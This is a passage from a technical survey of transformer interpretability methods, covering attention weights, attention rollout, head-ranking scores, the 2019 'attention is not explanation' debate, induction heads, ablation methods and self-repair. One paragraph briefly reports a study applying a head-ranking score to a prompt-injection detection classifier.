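$$c_j = \frac{\langle o,\, a_j v_j W_O \rangle}{\|o\|^2} = a_j \cdot \frac{\|v_j W_O\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o,\, v_j W_O)$$

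These values sum to 1 and can be negative. If we treat the head output as a single number, the values for the three tokens are 0.06, 1.07 and −0.13. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, but only 8% at the first token.

To compare the measures, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by each one, set the value vectors of the top or bottom tokens to zero, and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In all four models, contribution weights were best at separating tokens that mattered from those that didn't, and plain attention weights were worst. In the main test they did not remove sinks, because removing them breaks the model and would have made plain attention weights look even worse.

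Contribution weights measure a token's share of one attention layer's output, but most of that output may have nothing to do with time. For horizon classification, it makes more sense to project each weighted value vector onto $u_{\text{long}} - u_{\text{short}}$, the direction that separates the two labels. This gives the contributions in the worked example.

### Attention rollout

None of these corrections deals with mixing in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the weights back through the layers to the original tokens. In its usual form it averages each layer's heads into one matrix $W$ and adds the identity matrix, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward:

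$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives each input token a share. For example, the quotation mark might attend to the full stop with weight 0.8 in layer 2, and the full stop to "years" with weight 0.9 in layer 1. With both weights halved, this path adds 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 to the share for "years", even if the quotation mark doesn't attend to "years" directly.

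Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for plain attention. Rollout had almost no advantage in DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on classifying sentiment. For that test they compared the scores with gradients, another estimate of each word's importance, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain attention.

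Rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the lack of tests against importance labels made independently of the model. It proposes using gradients to produce a separate map for each possible answer. Rollout gives only one map, which cannot show whether a token favours "short" or "long".

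Attention sinks make rollout much worse in current models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is biased towards early tokens when positions can attend only to earlier text. If every position gave 0.7 of its attention to the first token, each layer would move 35% of the remaining credit to that token. The first token can attend only to itself, so it would keep all the credit it received and hold almost 99% after ten layers.

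### The influence score

The influence score, which Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) proposed in September, ranks heads instead of tokens. For head $h$ in layer $k$ it is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h} \cdot C_{k,h} \cdot \alpha_k$$

The first factor is the head's direct term in the logit difference. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of what all the attention layers contribute to the residual stream. Both shares use a formula from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), based on how much the whole vector would shrink if the component were subtracted. If the head in the worked example had a 30% share of its layer and the layer had a 10% share of the total, the head's score would be 0.149 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.0045.

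Bouger and colleagues applied the score to a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts meant to override a model's instructions. They ranked the heads by their scores on correctly detected injections and removed the top six. The classifier then detected 257 fewer injections, out of about 10,000 in the dataset. It detected 161 fewer when they instead removed the six heads with the largest direct terms, and 117 fewer when they removed the six with the largest shares.

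The result for harmless prompts was much weaker. Removing the six heads with the highest scores for these prompts reduced the number of correct labels by only 9 out of about 20,000. Removing heads ranked by the direct term alone lowered F1, the study's overall measure of detection, by more (0.015 against 0.009), but the classifier then labelled 47 more harmless prompts correctly. The study did not test the removal of six random heads for comparison, so even the drop of 257 is hard to judge.

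The score also counts the size of a head's output twice, since a larger output tends to raise both the direct term and the share. More seriously, like the direct term, it leaves out what later layers do with that output. They may not use it, as in the date calculations where removing a readable direction left the answers unchanged, or they may greatly amplify its effect. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that activations in the middle layers are not yet in the form the final layer uses, so comparing them directly with the final labels can misjudge a head. The highest scores were mostly in the last two layers, perhaps partly because late heads have few components after them and act more directly on the answer.

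## Do attention weights predict what changes the output?

We can tell from the arithmetic of a single head that a large weight can have little effect, but not how often this happens in trained models. Three pairs of researchers tested this in 2019 and drew different conclusions. Jain and Wallace began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which mainly studied recurrent networks. These networks read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The one in the paper read in both directions, so the vector for each word also reflected the words around it. A single attention layer weighted and summed these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. The tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes.

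### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative review, the word "waste" stood out on the attention map, and the model gave a score of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight.

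They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same. For one alternative set of weights $\tilde{\alpha}$, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 0.69, its maximum, when no word has weight in both. The search came close to this maximum for many texts. In the film review, it produced a map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", while the score stayed at 0.01.

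Diabetes was an exception, because moving the weights usually changed the prediction when the model had labelled a patient diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes almost always indicate the diagnosis, so the model needs to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown that a trained model would produce the alternative weights. The component that computes a model's weights is trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that alternatives exist, because an average film review has 179 tokens and the model reduces their weights to a single number. Like film review classification, horizon classification has only two labels, so alternative weights should be just as easy to find there.

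To learn how much attention weights normally vary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film-review sentences, the weights were similar in all eight. The weights already varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less striking. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on the two-label tasks, but the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried this training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not obtain different weights.

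The objection matters less for locating a task, because finding out what drives one particular model's output requires changing one part and holding the rest fixed, as activation patching does. The shuffling experiment has a different weakness, which is that a recurrent network can spread the meaning of "waste" over the vectors of neighbouring words, so the model may still depend on "waste" when the attention weight on "waste" moves to "was".

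### Ranking words by weight

Even if other attention weights would give the same prediction, the words with the largest weights might still matter most. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the prediction would change if the word's input changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. The other was how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word.

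For film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across the classification tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Measuring each word's importance by deleting it, instead of using gradients, gave similar results. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion is a gold standard and that hundreds of irrelevant words may add noise. But gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the weights, which noise alone would not explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing.

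Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied models that sorted documents into five or ten classes, such as topics or star ratings. They tested the attention weights by setting one to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1 and running the final layer again. This is like masking a token in a transformer head, except that the model has already read the whole text.

In the main model, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. However, the two removals often had almost the same effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In all four datasets, at least 84% of documents kept their label whichever of the two sentences was removed. In 8% to 12% of documents,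 removing the top sentence changed the label but removing the random one did not.

If the label stays the same when a sentence is removed, that is weak evidence that the sentence doesn't matter, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor score for patching. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the label changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by weight usually did better than a random order, but ranking by gradient often did better still. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the weight ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

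How much a model mixes information from different words seems to explain much of this. When each vector could draw only on a few neighbouring words, the label changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing, the weights ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace saw the same pattern. In a simple model that processed each word separately, the correlation between weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The weights were a reasonable guide to the vectors that the attention layer combined, but a much poorer guide to the original words.

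### Whether the learned weights are useful

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed learned attention by retraining each one with equal weights on all words. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They concluded that some of the datasets in the dispute were poor test cases, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". But a model trained with equal weights can learn to compensate in its other parameters, so this result doesn't establish that the original model's output didn't depend on its attention weights.

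Their most favourable evidence for attention comes from a second test. They trained a small network that sees each word without its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights from another source. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
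| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were more useful to the small network than the weights it learned for itself, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's were much worse. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, and another network can use it. In Huang's ranking of claims, this is closer to decodability than to the effect of an intervention, because the result shows what a second network can use, not what would change the first network's output.

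The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights reveal why the model made its prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that the weights provide one possible explanation among several. To locate a task, a researcher needs weights that predict the result of an intervention. Of the 2019 studies, Serrano and Smith's tests this most directly. They describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance, which fits the evidence from all three studies fairly well.

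### From one attention layer to many heads

These experiments mostly used recurrent networks and tested one attention layer at a time. In such a model, information from every word has to pass through that layer to reach the prediction. A transformer has many more routes to the prediction, because the residual stream carries each vector past every head and later layers process whatever a head has moved. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently.

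Attention weights could be a worse guide to what changes the output in a transformer, since any one head is a small part of the model. They could also be a better guide if heads specialise, because a distinctive pattern might then reveal a head's role. In a transformer, researchers also need to know which heads matter, not only which positions.

### Finding the positions that matter

In a small transformer trained on a number theory task, attention weights and patching differ on which input positions matter. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) trains a two-layer model to predict whether an elliptic curve, given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, has rank 0 or 1. A rank-0 curve has finitely many rational solutions, and a rank-1 curve has infinitely many. The model's input is a list of 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, each rescaled. For a prime $p$, $a_p$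 comes from counting the equation's solutions in arithmetic modulo $p$. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others; for example, $a_{26} = a_2 \cdot a_{13}$. The model classifies about 99% of curves correctly.

Konda trained 50 such models and chose the most typical one for closer study. For 200 pairs of curves, Konda copied the activation at one position from a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve and calculated the normalised recovery. The table compares some of these recovery scores with the attention weights of one head in the first layer.

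| Position | Recovery | Rank by recovery | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | 1 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 3 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | 5 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | outside the top ten | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but gets almost no attention. Position 11 gets slightly more attention than position 13 but has less than a third of the effect. Konda considers this a new instance of Jain and Wallace's finding.

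Attention weights did correctly indicate that prime positions matter more than composite ones. In the typical model, prime positions got 1.6 to 7.6 times as much attention as composite positions. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects on the output were prime, although primes make up only about a quarter of the input.

The exact order of the primes is less certain. All the effects are small, and the ten largest add up to a recovery of only 0.2. The input also repeats information, so copying position 13 without position 26 produces a list of numbers that no real curve could have, and the model's response to such a list may not reflect how it normally works. Konda's analysis of the second layer's MLP suggests a different order. The most informative neuron there weights the primes almost exactly in proportion to $\log p / p$, as a known formula does (a rank correlation of 0.997).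 This gives position 11 about twice the weight of position 31. This is evidence from only one neuron, but the disagreement may come partly from the patching.

The evidence for attention weights is more favourable in models that answer questions about videos. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave such models a description of an event and asked when it happens. They scored the answers by overlap, the time shared by the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover. They then blocked attention from the description to the video in one head at a time and measured how much the overlap fell. Blocking most heads made almost no difference. The five heads that mattered most put more of their attention on the true interval than chance would predict.

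If the model's first answer looked unreliable, Du and colleagues then used this attention to cut the video down to its most relevant part and asked the model again. Whether this helped depended on the choice of heads, as the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on one dataset show.

| Heads that supply the attention | Average overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model's first answer) | 59.4 |
| All heads | 57.5 |
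| Five random heads | 58.3 |
| Heads ranked 6th to 10th by blocking | 60.6 |
| Top five heads by blocking | 61.9 |

Averaging the attention maps of all heads, a common way to read them, made the answers worse. Even the best five heads needed a correction for attention sinks, so Du and colleagues ran the model on a blank video and used the result to remove attention that appears regardless of the video's content. Without this correction, the overlap was 60.4.

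The choice of row in the attention map also matters. The five heads attended to the correct part of the video while the model processed the description, but its attention often moved to another striking scene while it generated the times, and the wrong answer matched that scene. To check whether this shift caused errors, Du and colleagues changed only the five heads' attention during generation, raising it on the interval they had attended to earlier and lowering it elsewhere. The overlap rose from 59.4 to 60.9. This is good evidence that the weights of these heads affect the answer, though steering them towards a wrong interval would be a useful control.

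The study gives less support to choosing heads from their attention maps, because Du and colleagues first found the important heads by intervening and only then looked at where those heads attend.

### Finding the heads that matter

Concentration alone is a poor guide to which heads matter. TabPFN, the table model, has two equally concentrated heads in its first layer, but only Head 2 mattered when removed. Gupta and colleagues tested the model, which has 18 layers with three heads each, on artificial tables. When the target was $a \cdot b + c$, removing Head 2 from the first layer changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head from any layer.

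Gupta and colleagues also report a case where attention concentration and patching effects agree. Head 2's attention is most concentrated in layer 6 (counting from 0), with a normalised entropy of 0.21. Patching Head 2 on the $a \cdot b + c$ task also had its largest effect in that layer. On a second task with 50 input columns, patching it had the largest effect in layer 13, where its entropy was also low, at 0.31.

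This agreement is rather loose. On the second task, entropy was again lowest in layer 6, so choosing by entropy alone would have given the wrong layer. The patch in layer 13 also moved the prediction away from the clean value. On the first task, Head 0 had an equally large patching effect in layer 13, although its attention was broad in most layers. Removing Head 2 mattered most in layers 0 and 16, but patching it mattered most elsewhere, so an attention map can hardly agree with both interventions.

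The match was much clearer in very small transformers. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 models, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The models read groups of three symbols and learned to predict the symbols still to come. In each group, one symbol reflects a hidden cause and the other two reflect its effects. Attention was more concentrated in the first layer in 31 models and in the second layer in the other 14.

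Mohammadpour and Franke took two sequences that called for different predictions and copied one layer's attention output from one run into the other. Copying the output of the concentrated layer transferred a large part of the difference between the predictions, while copying that of the diffuse layer transferred almost nothing. Copying both transferred no more than copying the concentrated layer's output alone. The important layer varied from model to model, so its position cannot explain the result.

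This was an easy test, however, because there were only two heads. The map also showed which head was important but not what information it carried. The head attended to the same positions whatever the symbols were, so the difference between symbols had to come from the value vectors. Copying the vector that bypasses attention also transferred 0.469 of the difference, so the head carried only part of it.

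The strongest evidence that a pattern can identify important heads in a large model comes from induction heads. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In the sequence "A B C D A B", an induction head at the second "B" attends to "C", which helps the model predict "C" next. Researchers measure this by giving the model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice in a row and averaging one particular weight:

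$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. For example, the token at position $N+1$ repeats the first token, so an induction head attends from there to position 2. A head that always put all its weight on the position after the earlier copy would score 1.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, used this score on GPT-2 models. They gave each model a random list followed by a repeat of its middle item, and the models tended to predict the item that had originally followed it. Removing the heads with scores above 0.01, about 5% of all heads, eliminated this tendency. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also found that removing high-scoring heads weakened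 the tendency, most clearly when 50 or 100 were removed.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the 100 highest-scoring heads lowered the next item's probability to about 0.0002. Removing 100 random heads from outside the top 300 left it at 0.006, close to its usual level. In several other models, removing random heads raised this probability. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally reduce this kind of recall.

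They also showed the models worked examples, then asked them to repeat lists of 14 letters in order. The table gives the probability that a model follows a recalled letter with the correct next letter.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
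| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads clearly does more damage than removing 50 random heads, especially in the two instruction-tuned models. When 100 heads are removed, random heads matter nearly as much in some models, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they matter more. Removing that many heads probably damages the models too much for the comparison to be meaningful. An experiment that tested only the removal of 100 heads could have missed the special role of induction heads in recall.

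Removing a head removes both its attention pattern and everything it copies, so Bajaj and colleagues also kept the heads in place but made them attend evenly to the whole sequence. This also weakened the preference for the next item, though less than removing the heads did, so where these heads attend affects the output.

The scores are harder to interpret in the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B's heads averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the top 50 may not be a distinct group. The average is also surprisingly high for a model whose first token receives 71% of the attention on ordinary text, although the scores were measured on random repeated lists, which are an unusual input.

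### When attention is a good guide

The attention pattern was more specific in the successful cases than in the failures. The induction score, which researchers defined from an account of how induction heads work, measures whether a head attends to the one position that holds the answer. Low entropy only means that a head attends to few positions, whichever they are, and both of TabPFN's concentrated heads did that. Gupta and colleagues suggest looking next at which columns Head 2 attends to, which would allow a more specific prediction.

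It also seems to matter whether the input contains the information in one place or several. In a list of random words, only one position shows what came next, so some head has to attend to it. The diabetes notes were probably similar, with a few decisive words. A film review may express the same opinion many times, and the elliptic-curve input repeats its information by construction. In the last two cases, a model can attend to one copy and still give the same answer without it.

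Attention weights were also better at broad distinctions than at exact rankings. They separated prime positions from composite ones but did not identify the most important prime. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, the sentence with the highest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but ranking sentences by weight was a poor way to find the smallest set that would change the label. These patterns come from a few studies of very different models, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

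If they hold for horizon classification, attention weights should be a better guide when a sentence states its horizon. In such a sentence, only a phrase like "in five years" reveals the answer, and a head that moves this information must read it from that phrase or from a later position that already contains it. In "developing a tax-optimized estate plan", several words suggest the long term, so the weight on any one of them should predict less about what changes the output.

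A fair test would define the expected pattern before anyone looks at the attention maps. For example, one could score each head by how much attention the final quotation mark gives to the time phrase, then remove the highest-scoring heads and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers. The other heads need testing individually too, because a head that puts little weight on the phrase can still copy a large value vector from it.

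## Removing heads and interpreting the loss

The simplest way to test a head that looks important on an attention map is ablation, which means removing the head's output and measuring how much worse the answer gets. This loss is easy to misread because it depends on what replaces the output and on how later components change in response. It also means little unless we compare it with the loss from removing other heads.

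### What replaces the output

The residual stream is a sum, so removing a head means replacing its output with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, often chosen at random.

Suppose a head adds 5 to the difference between two scores, "long" minus "short", when a sentence concerns the long term, and 3 when it concerns the short term. The other components together always add −4, so the difference is 1 for long-term sentences and −1 for short-term ones, and the model answers both correctly.

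| What replaces the head's output | Long-term sentence | Short-term sentence | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Both right |
| Zero | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | "Short" both times |
| Average output | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | No preference |
| Output on a sentence with the opposite horizon | 3 − 4 = −1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Both wrong |

Only the difference of 2 in the head's output carries information about the horizon. The rest is a constant that the other components offset. Zero ablation removes both, so it measures how the model performs without the head's output. Mean ablation keeps the constant and measures how much the model depends on the part that varies between prompts. Resample ablation tests whether the answer changes when the head carries information about a different sentence. If that sentence is the matched partner, resample ablation is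 the same as activation patching from the corrupted run into the clean one.

If this head wrote values between 3 and 5 throughout training, the later components adjusted to that range and never received a 0. The preference for "short" after zeroing comes from this mismatch, not from missing information about the horizon. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both remove only what varies across the chosen prompts. Averaging over horizon prompts keeps the head's contribution to answering with a label at all, while averaging over ordinary web text probably doesn't.

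The head in the example never outputs its average, 4, so mean ablation still substitutes a slightly unnatural value. Resample ablation uses only real outputs, but the result depends on which prompt supplies them, so it has to be repeated with many prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. For a pair of sentences and a replacement value $v$, the dose is

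$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's normal values on the two sentences, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other sentence minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information that separates the sentences, and −1 swaps in the other sentence's value. In the example, zeroing gives a dose of −4 on the long-term sentence and 4 on the short-term one. Both doses push the answer towards "short" four times as hard as a real short-term sentence does. The dose differs from pair to pair, so an average loss mixes interventions of different strengths.

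The choice between zeros and averages can matter less for heads with a large effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages, a difference well within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

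### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Zeroing a head after the output projection instead of before it can do more harm than choosing a poor replacement value. The projection mixes the heads of a layer, so zeroing an equally long slice of its result removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

Huang found this mistake in existing software and measured its consequences. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four random words. For example, the right answer after "A B C D. A B C" is "D". Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with both versions of the code. The losses from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common.

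A study with this mistake would still produce a plausible ranking, so readers should check where the zeroing happens. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), for example, states that it zeroes the input to the output projection. Huang's code includes an easy-to-copy test that checks that only the chosen head's numbers change.

### Five heads with a clear effect but no clear task

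Huang then used the correct version to test whether the most important heads for copying are specific to copying, with adding two numbers as the unrelated task. GPT-2 small copied correctly 99.5% of the time and never gave the right sum. Accuracy on sums therefore could not fall, and accuracy on copying could hide smaller losses, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

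Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest losses, and the other half to measure the losses again. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen heads. All these losses are averages over heads removed one at a time.

| Average effect of removing one head (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
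|---|---|---|
| Loss on copying, five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Loss on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Loss on copying, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Loss on copying minus loss on sums, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Loss on copying minus loss on sums, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A loss of 0.412 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about a third. The effect on copying is clearly real, because none of the random sets in either comparison did as much damage, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974).

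It is doubtful that the effect is specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, removing the same heads also raised the loss on sums by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the increase on copying. The increase was 0.139 nats larger on copying, but about 8% of random sets of heads produced a gap at least that large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the gap shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, while the effect on copying held up. In DistilGPT2, the effect was specific to copying (p = 0.001), so the result depends on the model.

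Three of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first layer, where heads tend to matter for every task. This kind of copying also normally needs heads in two successive layers, so these three can at most prepare its input. Sums are not an ideal comparison because GPT-2 cannot do them, so the loss on sums may only reflect how readily the model predicts numbers. A task that GPT-2 does well would make a stronger test.

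### Models that work without most of their heads

Removing a head often causes only a small loss, which is harder to interpret than a large one. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 heads that process the English sentence changed the score significantly when removed, and in half of those cases the score improved. Most layers needed only one head. The exception was the last layer that links the French text to the English, where keeping only one head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by at least 13.5 points.

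Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply. Ordering the heads by a gradient-based score worked better than ordering them by the loss from removing each one alone, so that loss was an imperfect guide to the effect of removing several heads together.

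Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and trained the model to close as many gates as possible without harming its translations. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

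Voita and colleagues continued to train the encoder while closing the gates, so the remaining heads could learn to take over. Their result shows that a model can translate with few heads, but the original model may still have used the other 38. Michel and colleagues did no retraining. Their losses may have been small either because the removed heads did little or because other parts of the model made up for them at once.

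### Two heads that cover for each other

Later components often compensate for a removed one, which researchers call self-repair. In a simple case, head A reads "in five years" and adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, can read the same phrase, but it adds 3 only if A's contribution is missing from the residual stream.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Logit difference | Loss |
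|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing A or B alone suggests that neither head matters, but removing both reduces the model to chance. A's direct term in the logit difference is 3, which would at least be a reason to examine A. B's direct term and loss are both 0, the same as for a head unrelated to the task, so neither measure gives a reason to examine B.

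Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any score based on its activation, its gradient and its removal alone. Their solution is to measure a head's loss twice, with A in place and with A removed:

$$\text{growth}_B = \text{loss}(B \mid A \text{ removed}) - \text{loss}(B \mid A \text{ present})$$

For B this is 3 − 0 = 3, while for an irrelevant head it is 0. In practice, Gong and colleagues use the change in the model's whole output distribution instead of the logit difference, so the method doesn't require the right answer, though a researcher still has to supply A.

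### How much later components make up

The best-known case of self-repair occurs when GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". When Gong and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

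To check that the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because components after the backups also compensated.

The growth score also separated the eight backups from other heads with an area under the curve of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed sets of three other heads instead of the Name Movers, choosing sets whose removal did similar damage, the area fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with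 how much a head repaired.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, replacing each layer's output with output from 15 other prompts. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout.

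In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested the removal of single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution to the logit that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. Many heads in late layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after the removal. Correcting every measured loss by a fixed percentage would therefore not work.

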